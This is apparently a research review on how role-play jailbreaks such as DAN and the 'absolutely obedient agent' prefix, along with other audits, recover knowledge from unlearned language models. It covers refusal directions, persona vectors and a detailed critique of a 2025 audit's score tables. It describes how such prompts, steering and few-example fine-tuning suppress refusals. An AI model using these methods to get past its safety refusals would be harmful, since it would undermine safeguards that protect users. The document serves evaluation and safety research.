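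Removing the direction barely affected the models' knowledge. Among the largest models of the five families, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 1.4 points. Refusal in these models was therefore separable from the knowledge behind it. An auditor hopes to find the same separation in a model that outputs "I don't know", and later experiments have looked for it in unlearned models.

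Arditi and colleagues conceded that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template markers that follow the instruction. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful instructions it refused, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless instructions it accepted. The earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

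A second experiment tested the difference by intervention. The researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. In Llama 2 the two directions are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 according to Zhao and colleagues. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle.)

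A role could therefore remove the refusal without changing how the model classifies the request, and DAN appears to do this. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during successful jailbreaks. DAN prompts suppressed only the refusal signal, an attack that rewords the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and one that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both. With DAN, both signals were strong again while the model was writing its answer, but it kept going, as we would expect if alignment is shallow.

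In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrapped harmful requests and matched harmless ones in four role-play prompts, then tracked the difference between the two kinds of request inside models from three families. When the role overcame a refusal, the difference remained strong at the request but shrank at the markers just before the reply. Adding the lost difference back at those markers restored refusals, so its loss was a cause of the compliance. The researchers also tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large one alongside the others, so it is risky to predict the effect of a short obedient-agent prefix from that of a full DAN prompt.

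However, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined. The signal also may not always measure harmfulness. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. If a jailbreak leaves the end of the request unchanged, the reading might stay the same only because the last token did. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over the whole request, but their harmful and harmless versions still differ in wording. Their success in restoring refusals is much stronger evidence than the persistence of the signal.

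A role that overcomes safety refusals may not overcome an "I don't know" response trained through unlearning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or policy were more like one another than like refusals based on inability, and a trained "I don't know" seems closer to a refusal based on inability. However, steering with any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, so the types also seem to share a mechanism.

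### Persona representations

The same subtraction can produce a direction for a character trait, called a persona vector. It is the average activation over replies that show the trait minus the average over replies that don't. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computed such vectors for 53 traits, including evil, humorous and conscientious, by giving models opposite instructions about how to behave.

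Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies per role, and kept the replies that a second model judged to be in character. The main difference among the resulting vectors was the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The models' default assistant character was close to the second end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default character's average activation minus the average over all the fully played roles.

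They then tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the combinations, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end significantly lowered the rate. A gentler method, which only stops the activations from leaving the Assistant's usual range, cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without reducing scores on tests of ability.

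In these results, unlike in the refusal experiments, the role changed the content of the model's answers as well as its willingness to give them. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model back towards the Assistant, it usually still answered, but with harmless advice instead of harmful advice. Pushing a model away from the Assistant encouraged it to invent things. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In an audit, a role could therefore add to the guessing that DAN-style rules already encourage.

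Distance from the Assistant explains only part of the effect. It correlated only moderately with harmful replies (between 0.39 and 0.52), and a demon was much more harmful than an angel although the two were about equally far away. An obedient agent is especially hard to explain by distance, since obedience is part of what makes an assistant useful. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona. It was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model can evidently become more compliant without becoming less of an assistant.

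Adding the compliant direction to Llama's activations lowered its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. But only 42.2 percent of the replies actually complied, and 56.2 percent were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 69.0 to 31.9 percent.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Their main evidence is that removing the compliant direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8 percent. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so this step mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it two layers later, which is a fairer test, restored refusals to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction at that same later layer left them at 1.6 percent. Their conclusion therefore holds for activations that researchers have altered directly, but they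 did not test whether an obedient-agent prompt moves a model along the same direction.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) offers more direct evidence, because it extracts the persona component from an actual role-play prompt. In a model that isn't a standard transformer, strengthening the refusal direction reduced the attack's success rate to 38.0 percent, while removing only the persona component left it at 79.5 percent. Doing both reduced it to 17.5 percent. The role therefore seems to do more than weaken the refusal signal, at least in models of that design. In the transformers, the persona component pointed the other way relative to refusal, so the result may not apply to the models that auditors usually test.

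*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait differently depending on the persona they adopt. All these directions may therefore be unreliable if they are measured in the default assistant and then applied to a model that is playing someone else.

### When lost behaviour comes back

A model's ability to refuse, like knowledge it was trained to forget, can seem lost but still be recoverable. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the ten-example AOA training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the share of harmful requests the model resisted fell from 100 percent to zero. They then trained it on ten other harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal from the original model, and the share rose to about 99 percent.

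The researchers argue that ten examples could not have retaught what the model had learned from more than 100,000, so the effects of the safety training must have remained. This inference is weaker than it seems, because ten examples may be enough to teach the habit from scratch if a few opening words account for most refusals. A model that refuses everything would also score about 99 percent on a test consisting of harmful requests.

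Their second experiment avoids this objection. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as where a person was born. Then they taught it about 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was close to 100 percent when they retrained the model after those 150 steps, and 96 percent when they retrained it after it had finished training on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call the temporary loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task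 alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task.

Zheng's group recovered the facts by retraining the model on the details of tens of thousands of people. A role-play prefix might have recovered none of them, so a role-play audit that recovers nothing is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the facts.

### Two predictions for unlearned models

Suppose that an unlearned model refuses a share $q$ of the questions about its forget set and answers a share $a$ of the others correctly. If refusals score zero, its score on plain questions is $U=(1-q)a$. A role-play prefix changes the two shares to $q'$ and $a'$, which gives a new score $A=(1-q')a'$. The change has two parts:

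$$A-U=(q-q')\,a+(1-q')(a'-a)$$

The first part is the gain from refusing less often, and the second is the gain or loss from a change in how accurate the answers are. The table uses invented numbers and an original score $O$ of 0.90.

| Unlearning | What the role does | Refusals, $q$ to $q'$ | Accuracy when answering, $a$ to $a'$ | Score, $U$ to $A$ | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-based | Removes refusals | 0.80 to 0.20 | 0.90 to 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.72 | 75% |
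| Suppression-based | Removes refusals | 0 to 0 | 0.30 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.30 | 0% |
| Suppression-based | Makes the prompt unfamiliar | 0 to 0 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 33% |

**If a role only removes refusals, it should help against refusal-based unlearning but do little against other kinds.** Competing objectives, shallow alignment and the refusal direction all imply this. An instruction to obey competes with a trained "I don't know", but it does not make "historical fiction" more probable than "romance" in a model that already answers. Even for refusal-based unlearning, the gain could be small if saying "I don't know" depends on a different direction from the safety refusals that obedient-agent prompts were designed to overcome.

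**If a role works by making the prompt unlike the training prompts, it should also help recover answers where the model was not taught to refuse.** Under mismatched generalization, training a model to forget an author using plain questions lowers the probability of the right answer after plain questions, but that probability may partly return after a paragraph about an obedient machine. The obedience would then be incidental, and a pirate role or an odd formatting instruction should work about as well.

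The persona research makes the second prediction more plausible but doesn't establish it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 malicious replies to prompts with a trigger word and 500 harmless replies to the same kind of prompt without one. The malicious character then appeared when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed close to its normal level. Training can evidently tie a behaviour to a context, so if every unlearning example addresses the default assistant, forgetting might become tied to that character in the same way. But a role can also lower accuracy, by encouraging a model to invent answers or by distracting a weak one, and $a'$ would then fall below $a$.

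A gain on a refusal-based model fits both predictions, so an auditor can't use it to tell which is right. Testing suppression-based models can distinguish them if the auditor counts refusals as well as correct answers. If the model hardly ever refuses with or without the role, fewer refusals can explain almost none of the change, and any improvement has to come from more accurate answers or luckier guesses.

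## Audits that put an obedient-agent prefix before the question

Most of the evidence about how role-play affects unlearned models comes from two studies. The first, from February 2024, tried two jailbreak prompts on a single model. The second, from May 2025, tested an obedient-agent prefix on 34 unlearned models. It reports scores for all of them, but those scores do not support some of its conclusions.

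### The first jailbreak test

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues compared the tests used in 17 earlier papers. None of those papers had used a jailbreak to try to recover unlearned knowledge, and the team knew of no other evaluation that had. They chose to test WHP, the model that Eldan and Russinovich had published with an invitation to attack it.

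They kept the original measure, Familiarity. The model continues a short passage about the characters, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 for references to the books that weren't already in the passage. A grade of 3, for an explicit name or a detail found only in Harry Potter, counts as 1. A grade of 2, for something typical of such stories, counts as 0.2, and lower grades count as 0. Familiarity is the average over all the passages. In one passage, Ron miscasts a spell while practising with Hermione. Llama-2 wrote that the spell made Hermione shrink, and WHP wrote that it opened a portal in the living room.

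Without a jailbreak, WHP had a Familiarity score of 0.09, 77 percent below the original Llama-2, which must have scored about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007 for the same unlearned model. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, which may explain the gap. Familiarity scores are probably comparable only within a study.

One of the two jailbreak prompts gave the model the role of an expert who knows everything about the books. The other assigned no role and had the user ask for help remembering stories that a grandmother used to read aloud. Both followed patterns that Shen and colleagues had documented, but neither demanded obedience or forbade the model to refuse. Lynch and colleagues report "modest increases" in WHP's Familiarity, in absolute terms and relative to Llama-2. They show the sizes only in a bar chart.

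The role may not have caused even these increases. Both prompts name Harry Potter as the subject, which a model trained to treat the text as unfamiliar might otherwise miss. Putting a summary of the series or the first lines of the first book before the passage also raised WHP's score. The researchers also told the models to act as if they knew nothing about the books. Llama-2's Familiarity score fell but stayed above WHP's, which hardly changed. A persona can evidently change this score without changing what the model knows.

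Their other tests found much more retained knowledge. On trivia questions from a set of 1,239 written partly with GPT-4, WHP did better than the original model at giving short answers and nearly as well at choosing between two options. The unlearning training had discouraged Harry Potter vocabulary in running text but apparently had little effect on question answering. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could pick out the right answer to easy questions as accurately for WHP as for Llama-2. Further training on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, brought WHP's Familiarity close to the original's. A separate study, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), used no further training and reports ten queries in which WHP named Harry Potter outright twice and once produced a character called "voldemar grunther".

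By early 2024 there was good evidence that WHP retained much of what it was meant to forget, and jailbreak prompts were among the weaker ways of showing this.

### How the 2025 audit worked

Chen and colleagues used three of the four test beds: WHP, TOFU and RWKU. Their six unlearning algorithms are gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, DPO towards fabricated answers, rejection tuning, and gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The results also cover two methods missing from that list, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and AltPO, and the WHP test bed adds keyword replacement.

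The TOFU models are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had learned about all the fictional authors and then unlearned two, ten or twenty of them (1, 5 or 10 percent). For RWKU, the researchers made Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini forget 10, 20 or 30 famous people, and always asked about the same ten. All three models are small by 2026 standards.

They used five prompt-based audit methods, some of them in combination:

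- AOA tells the model to imagine being a machine that always obeys.
- In-context examples put several questions and answers about the same subject before the question.
- Masking replaces the target's name with a placeholder. It makes the question ambiguous, so they used it only together with examples.
- GCG is a search program that looks for a string of tokens to append to the question so that the model opens with something like "Sure, the answer is".
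- SoftGCG runs the same search on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which need not correspond to any real words.

Although the paper calls AOA a prefix, its one complete example puts the AOA text after the question. The order could matter, as it did for one of the roles Wei and colleagues tested. Later test suites put the jailbreak first, as *BLADE* (2026) does with two fixed prompts before each TOFU question, so their results may not be comparable with the paper's.

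The question sets were small, with 35 questions for WHP, 16 for the TOFU models that unlearned two authors, and 80 for those that unlearned ten. Each question in the 16-question set is worth 0.0625 of the final score. The paper gives no margins of error.

For WHP, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions and tested the original and unlearned models on them. They say they dropped every question that both models got right or both got wrong, which would leave only questions on which the models disagreed. Such a set exaggerates the loss, since Lynch and colleagues had found little difference on trivia in general. It also exaggerates the recovery, because if WHP missed a question partly through bad luck, almost any change to the prompt gives it another chance to answer correctly.

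The scores don't quite fit this account, however. A model that had failed nearly all 35 questions should score close to zero, but WHP scored 0.568. The printed instruction to GPT-4o is for exactly 35 questions, the same number that supposedly remained after filtering, so Chen and colleagues may not have applied the filter as described.

The TOFU results are similarly puzzling. The auditors rewrote the benchmark's questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences and kept only those that the model answered correctly before unlearning, which left 16 of about 40 in one set and 80 of about 200 in another. Yet the same model scored only 0.726 and 0.732 on these questions. The most likely reason is that the scores were computed with ROUGE, which gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. For example, "Geological writing" would score zero against the stored answer "Geology".

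A later version of the paper, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in San Diego in late 2025. Its abstract lists the same numbers of datasets, algorithms and audit methods. The scores below are from the first version.

### What the prefix recovered

The table gives the ROUGE scores for each model's single most probable answer. The recovered share is calculated from these scores, leaving out models that unlearned a tenth of TOFU, for which the paper gives no original score, and models whose score had dropped by less than 0.05.

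| Test bed | Unlearning | Original | Unlearned | With AOA | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Llama-3 | Rejection tuning, 20 people | 0.794 | 0.684 | 0.806 | 111% |
| | Rejection tuning, 30 people | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 103% |
| | DPO, 20 people | 0.794 | 0.616 | 0.648 | 18% |
| | DPO, 30 people | 0.794 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 11% |
| | Gradient ascent, 20 people | 0.794 | 0.661 | 0.608 | −40% |
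| | Gradient ascent, 30 people | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | −23% |
| WHP, Llama-2 | Keyword replacement | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 52% |
| TOFU, Llama-2 | Gradient ascent, 2 authors | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.346 | −70% |
| | Gradient ascent with penalty, 2 authors | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.344 | −71% |
| | Gradient difference, 2 authors | 0.726 | 0.525 | 0.384 | −70% |
| | Rejection tuning, 10 authors | 0.732 | 0.212 | 0.243 | 6% |
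| | NPO, 10 authors | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 1% |
| | SimNPO, 10 authors | 0.732 | 0.267 | 0.255 | −3% |

Phi-3 is missing from the table because unlearning had not lowered its scores, so there was nothing to recover. The original Phi-3 scored 0.629, and all twelve unlearned versions scored higher, between 0.695 and 0.774. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as more resilient to auditing than Llama. Scores also rose for the three Llama-3 models that the researchers treated with NPO, from an original 0.794 to 0.868 or 0.869. NPO can work on this test bed, since Jin and colleagues had used it to lower the same model's scores sharply, but it apparently failed in the 2025 audit.

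It is odd that unlearning should improve a model's score. One possible reason is that the extra training changed how the models phrased their replies. ROUGE recall doesn't penalise length, so a wordier reply is more likely to contain the stored answer.

These failures serve as an accidental control because they show what the prefix does to a model that has lost nothing. There are 17 such models: the twelve Phi-3 models, the three NPO models and two more Llama-3 models that had unlearned only ten people. AOA changed their scores by between −0.036 and +0.051. The gains of 0.122 and 0.349 for rejection tuning on Llama-3 are far outside that range, so they are clearly real effects of some kind. The gains for DPO, 0.032 and 0.022, are not distinguishable from the changes the prefix makes to models that have lost nothing.

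### Rejection tuning

On Llama-3 the prefix completely undid rejection tuning. The two models started at 0.684 and 0.456 and ended within 0.001 of each other. We would expect this if the longer training had taught the second model to refuse more often without removing any of its knowledge, and the prefix then stopped both models from refusing. AOA may slightly improve the score of even a model that never unlearned, which could explain the shares above 100 percent without the models having learned anything. The paper doesn't report how the prefix affects the original model.

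Chen and colleagues conclude that rejection tuning gives the best unlearning on RWKU without an audit but does much worse with one. It does do much worse with an audit on Llama-3, but their table contradicts the claim that it is best without one. DPO has the lowest score without an audit after unlearning 10 or 20 people, and gradient ascent has the lowest after 30.

They conclude more broadly that preference-based methods, including DPO and NPO, resist extraction better than refusal-based ones. They argue that a plausible false answer doesn't reveal that the model is withholding something. The DPO result on Llama-3 partly supports this, since the prefix recovered little of the loss. NPO caused no loss on the same model, so that result doesn't support their conclusion.

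The TOFU results are evidence against the claim that obedient-agent prompts break refusal-based unlearning. After unlearning ten authors, the rejection-tuned model scored lower than the NPO and SimNPO models on plain questions, and it still scored lowest when the researchers added the AOA prefix. The prefix recovered only 6 percent of the score the model had lost. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from only two versions of one model, both tested on real celebrities.

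The prefix may have failed on the fictional authors because it didn't stop the rejection-tuned model from refusing. The model had certainly learned to refuse, since it replied that it wasn't programmed to know which genre the invented author Hina Ameen writes in. Alternatively, the prefix may have stopped the refusals and the model then answered wrongly, since TOFU's facts are probably easier to damage than facts about celebrities. The researchers did not count refusals, so it is unclear which happened.

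### The headmaster of Hogwarts

The WHP result may be the most informative, because Eldan and Russinovich never trained that model to refuse. The prefix still recovered about half of the loss.

One of the questions that Chen and colleagues print asks who the headmaster of Hogwarts is. Given the question alone, the model falsely replied that the series has no character named "Headmaster of Hogwarts", rather than refusing to answer. With a prefix asking it to be an obedient machine, the model addressed the user as "my lord", mimed adjusting its glasses, and said that, according to the official records, the headmaster was Professor Albus Dumbledore for most of the series. Scored against the stored answer, "Albus Dumbledore", the first reply gets 0 and the second gets 1.

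If AOA worked only by removing refusals, it couldn't have turned this false answer into a true one. The result fits better with the other prediction, that an unfamiliar prompt puts the model in a situation unlike those in which it learned to give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues hint at this explanation when they observe that the successful prompts assign a role absent from the unlearning data.

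The average over 35 questions is harder to interpret than the example. Llama-2-Chat, from which WHP descends, already refused some questions, and a model that no longer recognises a name might refuse in the same way even if the unlearning method did not train it to. Some of the gain could therefore still come from fewer refusals. The obedience text also calls for the most complete information possible, which encourages longer replies, and ROUGE recall favours those. The gain of 0.211 amounts to about seven questions out of 35, and a filter like the one described above could easily inflate it.

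WHP also gave the same fact without any role-play when the question was reversed. Asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts. The researchers use this pair of questions to show that unlearning often covers only one direction of a fact. The reversed question also shows that the knowledge the prefix recovered wasn't especially well hidden.

They took AOA's success on WHP as a sign that keyword replacement is less effective than other methods, but the data don't establish this. They tested WHP with its own set of questions and tried no other unlearning method on WHP or those questions, so the difference could come from the questions or the subject as easily as from the method.

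### Scores that fell

In five of the 13 rows of the table, the prefix made the answers substantially worse. All five models had undergone gradient ascent or a close variant. On TOFU the recovered shares were about −70 percent, but each drop represents only about two and a half questions out of 16. These drops amount to little more than one observation, because the three methods are similar and the models unlearned the same two authors and answered the same questions.

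Gradient ascent is known to damage models, and a damaged model may be able to answer a plain question but fail when a paragraph of instructions is added. The correct answer to one TOFU question, about the occupation of a fictional author's father, is florist. The model answered "barber" after unlearning two authors with gradient ascent, and produced a row of capital Ts after unlearning ten. The Llama-3 model that had unlearned 30 people this way was also fragile. AOA lowered its score from 0.274 to 0.157, and putting worked examples before the question lowered it to 0.024.

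*Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports something similar with a different role-play jailbreak, the AIM prompt, which had worked well on early GPT models. The researchers used it on models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU. Those trained with gradient ascent and NPO still withheld the target answers, but they could hardly write coherently. A low score under a role-play prompt may therefore reflect a loss of language ability rather than especially thorough forgetting.

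The prompt itself could also have distracted the model. Before unlearning, the TOFU models were last trained on short questions with nothing after them, so a long instruction to be obedient was unlike anything in that training. To separate this distraction from damage from unlearning, the researchers would have had to give the same text to the original model. Lynch and colleagues gave their prompts to both the original and unlearned models.

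### The other audit methods

The scores for six of the models show that AOA was rarely the only method that worked. Each model's best score is in bold.

| Audit | Rejection tuning, 30 people | DPO, 30 people | Gradient ascent, 30 people | WHP | Gradient ascent, 2 authors | Rejection tuning, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.456 | 0.588 | 0.274 | 0.568 | 0.503 | 0.212 |
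| AOA | **0.805** | 0.610 | 0.157 | **0.779** | 0.346 | 0.243 |
| Examples | 0.804 | **0.673** | 0.024 | 0.770 | 0.555 | 0.281 |
| Masked, with examples | 0.779 | 0.646 | 0.014 | 0.688 | 0.525 | 0.295 |
| Masked, with examples and AOA | 0.778 | 0.639 | 0.057 | 0.495 | 0.393 | **0.317** |
| GCG | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.560 | 0.243 | 0.212 |
| SoftGCG | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.437 | 0.713 | 0.434 | 0.243 |
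| Activation perturbation | 0.525 | 0.488 | **0.538** | 0.650 | **0.590** | 0.253 |

A handful of questions and answers did as well as the command to obey against rejection tuning on Llama-3 (0.804 and 0.805). The model seems to have needed some change from a bare question, and a command to obey was only one way to provide it. On WHP, the two methods effectively tied, with AOA ahead by 0.009, or about a third of one question, although Chen and colleagues say that AOA "stands out" there.

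The tie favours AOA in one respect, because examples about the same person can give away part of an answer, while an instruction to obey contains no facts about anyone. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes as a general principle that an audit should supply as little information as possible. Examples also don't reliably help. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), question-and-answer pairs generally failed to bring knowledge back and sometimes reduced the scores further.

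Methods that work separately can interfere with each other. Masked examples alone raised WHP's score to 0.688, but adding AOA lowered it to 0.495, below the score for plain questions. So the effect of the obedience text depends on what else is in the prompt, and an auditor who tests only a combination may miss what one method alone would have revealed.

SoftGCG's scores should be treated with caution for a separate reason. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) had concluded a few months earlier that attacks of this kind are unsuitable for auditing unlearning. An optimiser that can freely set the numbers a model takes as input has a lot of room to push the model towards a chosen text.

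The last row is the researchers' own method, activation perturbation, or ActPert. It borrows its idea from the refusal direction. They take a question such as "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" and add random noise to the numbers that represent the name. They repeat this to get $n_p$ noisy copies, run them all through the model, and at layer $k$ compute

$$\delta_k=A_k-\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\hat A_k^{\,i}$$

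where $A_k$ holds the activations for the untouched question and $\hat A_k^{\,i}$ those for the $i$-th noisy copy. They then add $\delta_k$ to the activations while the model writes its answer. The stated aim is to make the question look less sensitive, so that the model treats it like any other.

The formula seems to do the reverse. The difference $\delta_k$ points from the blurred question towards the clear one, so adding it should strengthen whatever the name contributes, and subtracting it would blur the name. The noise also averages to zero, so $\delta_k$ should be small with many copies and largely random with few. The method may still work, but the proposed explanation is doubtful.

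ActPert did best on the Llama-3 model that had unlearned 30 people by gradient ascent, where AOA did worst. It raised the score to 0.538, recovering about half of the loss, while AOA lowered it. An auditor who had tried only AOA would have concluded that almost nothing was left in the model. On TOFU, though, ActPert had an advantage over the prompts, because the researchers compared several layers and noise levels on four of the TOFU models, chose layer 12 and a noise level of 0.01, and then reported those same scores as results. With noise of 0.04, the model that had unlearned two authors by gradient ascent would have scored 0.302 instead of 0.590, well below the 0.503 it scored without any audit.

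### Fifty answers instead of one

A chat service normally picks each word with some randomness, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues drew 50 answers to every question at temperature 2, a setting that makes unlikely words much more common. They report the average score and the average of each question's best score. The table compares these with the single-answer results. The recovered shares are again calculated from the printed scores.

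| Model | Recovered by AOA, single answer | Recovered by AOA, average of 50 | Best of 50, plain | Best of 50, with AOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning, 20 people | 111% | 52% | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Rejection tuning, 30 people | 103% | 56% | 0.922 | 0.947 |
| DPO, 30 people | 11% | −7% | 0.872 | 0.844 |
| Gradient ascent, 30 people | −23% | −11% | 0.566 | 0.468 |
| WHP | 52% | 12% | 0.944 | 0.963 |
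| Gradient ascent, 2 authors | −70% | −63% | 0.739 | 0.744 |

WHP's best answers already reached 0.944 without an audit, so the prefix had almost no room to improve them. AOA also lost its narrow lead over in-context examples, which averaged 0.545 against AOA's 0.487 and had the higher maximum, 0.997.

Chen and colleagues read the high maximums as evidence that knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove. That is probably true, but scoring the best of 50 answers is generous. Many of the answers are names or single words, and a model that guesses 50 times will get some of them right by luck. They did not run the same test on a model that had never read about these people or characters, so we don't know how many of the correct answers were luck. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, and a user who doesn't already know who ran Hogwarts could not pick it out of 50 replies.

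Part of the table of maximums is unreliable. For the Phi-3 models that unlearned 30 people with NPO and with rejection tuning, ten maximums across five audit columns match those of the corresponding Llama-3 models to the third decimal. Different models are unlikely to produce so many matches, so this looks like a copying error. The averages in the same rows differ.

Those averages are the steadiest figures in the paper, since each draws on 50 answers per question, and they show a clearer pattern than the single answers. With single answers, AOA raised the scores of 15 of the 34 models. With sampling, it raised only four averages, those of WHP and the three Llama-3 models with rejection tuning, one of which rose by just 0.005. It left one average unchanged and lowered the other 29, most of them slightly. The small gains for DPO and the one for rejection tuning on TOFU disappeared.

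## Role-play compared with other prompts and with automated search

In Chen and colleagues' audit, a few worked examples recovered about as much information from some models as a command to obey did. Role-play could therefore be a familiar test without being a strong one. In two benchmarks that compared it with other types of adversarial question, other types worked better. Automated search, in which one model keeps rewriting a question until another answers it, has recovered much more than plain questions do, but some of its successes seem to come from hints in the rewritten question.

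### RWKU's nine types of question

Jin and colleagues wrote nine types of adversarial question for RWKU and identified four as effective at eliciting knowledge that unlearning should have removed. They show the scores for each type only in a chart.

| Type | How it changes the question | Singled out as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | Puts a request or command to answer in front | Yes |
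| Affirmative suffix | Adds a phrase at the end that invites a positive reply | Yes |
| Role playing | Has the model answer as an expert, historian or scientist | No |
| Multiple choice | Offers several answers to pick from | Yes |
| Reverse query | Describes the person and asks for the name | Yes |
| Synonym manipulation | Swaps key terms, such as "pen name" for "nom de plume" | No |
| Background hint | Gives some facts about the person first | No |
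| In-context learning | Puts an answered question about the person first | No |
| Cross-lingual | Asks in French, German or Spanish | No |

Multiple choice and reverse queries may have worked because they are easier tasks. A model that knows nothing about a person can still pick the right option by luck. A reverse query asks for a famous person's name instead of a fact about them, and unlearning often covers only one direction of a fact. The other two effective types press the model to answer. They are more like an obedient-agent prompt than RWKU's own role-play questions are, so such a prompt could work because it commands the model to answer, rather than because it assigns a character.

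RWKU's role-play questions are mild. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) prints two of them. In one, the user claims to be a horror enthusiast and the model gets no role. In the other, the model has to pretend to be a lifelong fan of the singer Marie Osmond. Neither question requires obedience or forbids refusal, so RWKU's role-play results are weak evidence about AOA.

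The totals for all nine types are more informative. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B when Jin and colleagues updated all its parameters to forget one person at a time:

| Unlearning | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| DPO towards false answers | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 22.8 |

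If adversarial questions worked mainly by overcoming refusals, they should have weakened rejection tuning most. They weakened it somewhat, but they weakened gradient ascent more, and rejection tuning still had the lowest adversarial score in the table. But in Chen and colleagues' audit, AOA completely undid rejection tuning on the same model. The difference may be due to AOA's demand for obedience, or Jin and colleagues may have trained the refusals in much more thoroughly. Their model scored 13.4 on direct questions, while the two models that AOA restored had scored about 46 and 68 without it.

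Adversarial questions can also be easier than direct ones before any unlearning. Phi-3 initially scored 47.4 on the direct questions and 55.8 on the adversarial ones. Rejection tuning barely changed these scores, to 46.6 and 55.4, but an auditor who saw only the later pair might think the adversarial wording had recovered nearly nine points of lost knowledge.

The results for PURGE, Zaradoukas and colleagues' own method, also call for caution. PURGE rewards a model for replies that avoid a list of 50 terms associated with the person. They describe it as robust to eight of the nine types, but they count any score below the original model's as robust, even if the fall is small. Over all nine types, Phi-3's score fell from 0.601 to 0.481, so four fifths of it remained. When asked to fill in the title of Marie Osmond's first single, "Paper Roses", the unlearned model wrote "Paper Rosie", and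 it gave the same reply when pretending to be a fan. The role had no effect, but an answer so close to the real title is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the song.

Whether adversarial wording helps seems to depend on the text used for unlearning. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) ran RWKU on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to sentences about the person, to the person's full name, or to just the last token of the name. All four models trained on sentences scored higher on adversarial questions than on direct ones, while all eight trained on the full name or its last token scored lower, sometimes by less than a point. With gradient ascent on Llama, for example, the model trained on sentences scored 66.5 on direct questions and 72.9 on adversarial ones,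 while the model trained on the last token scored 66.7 and 58.6.

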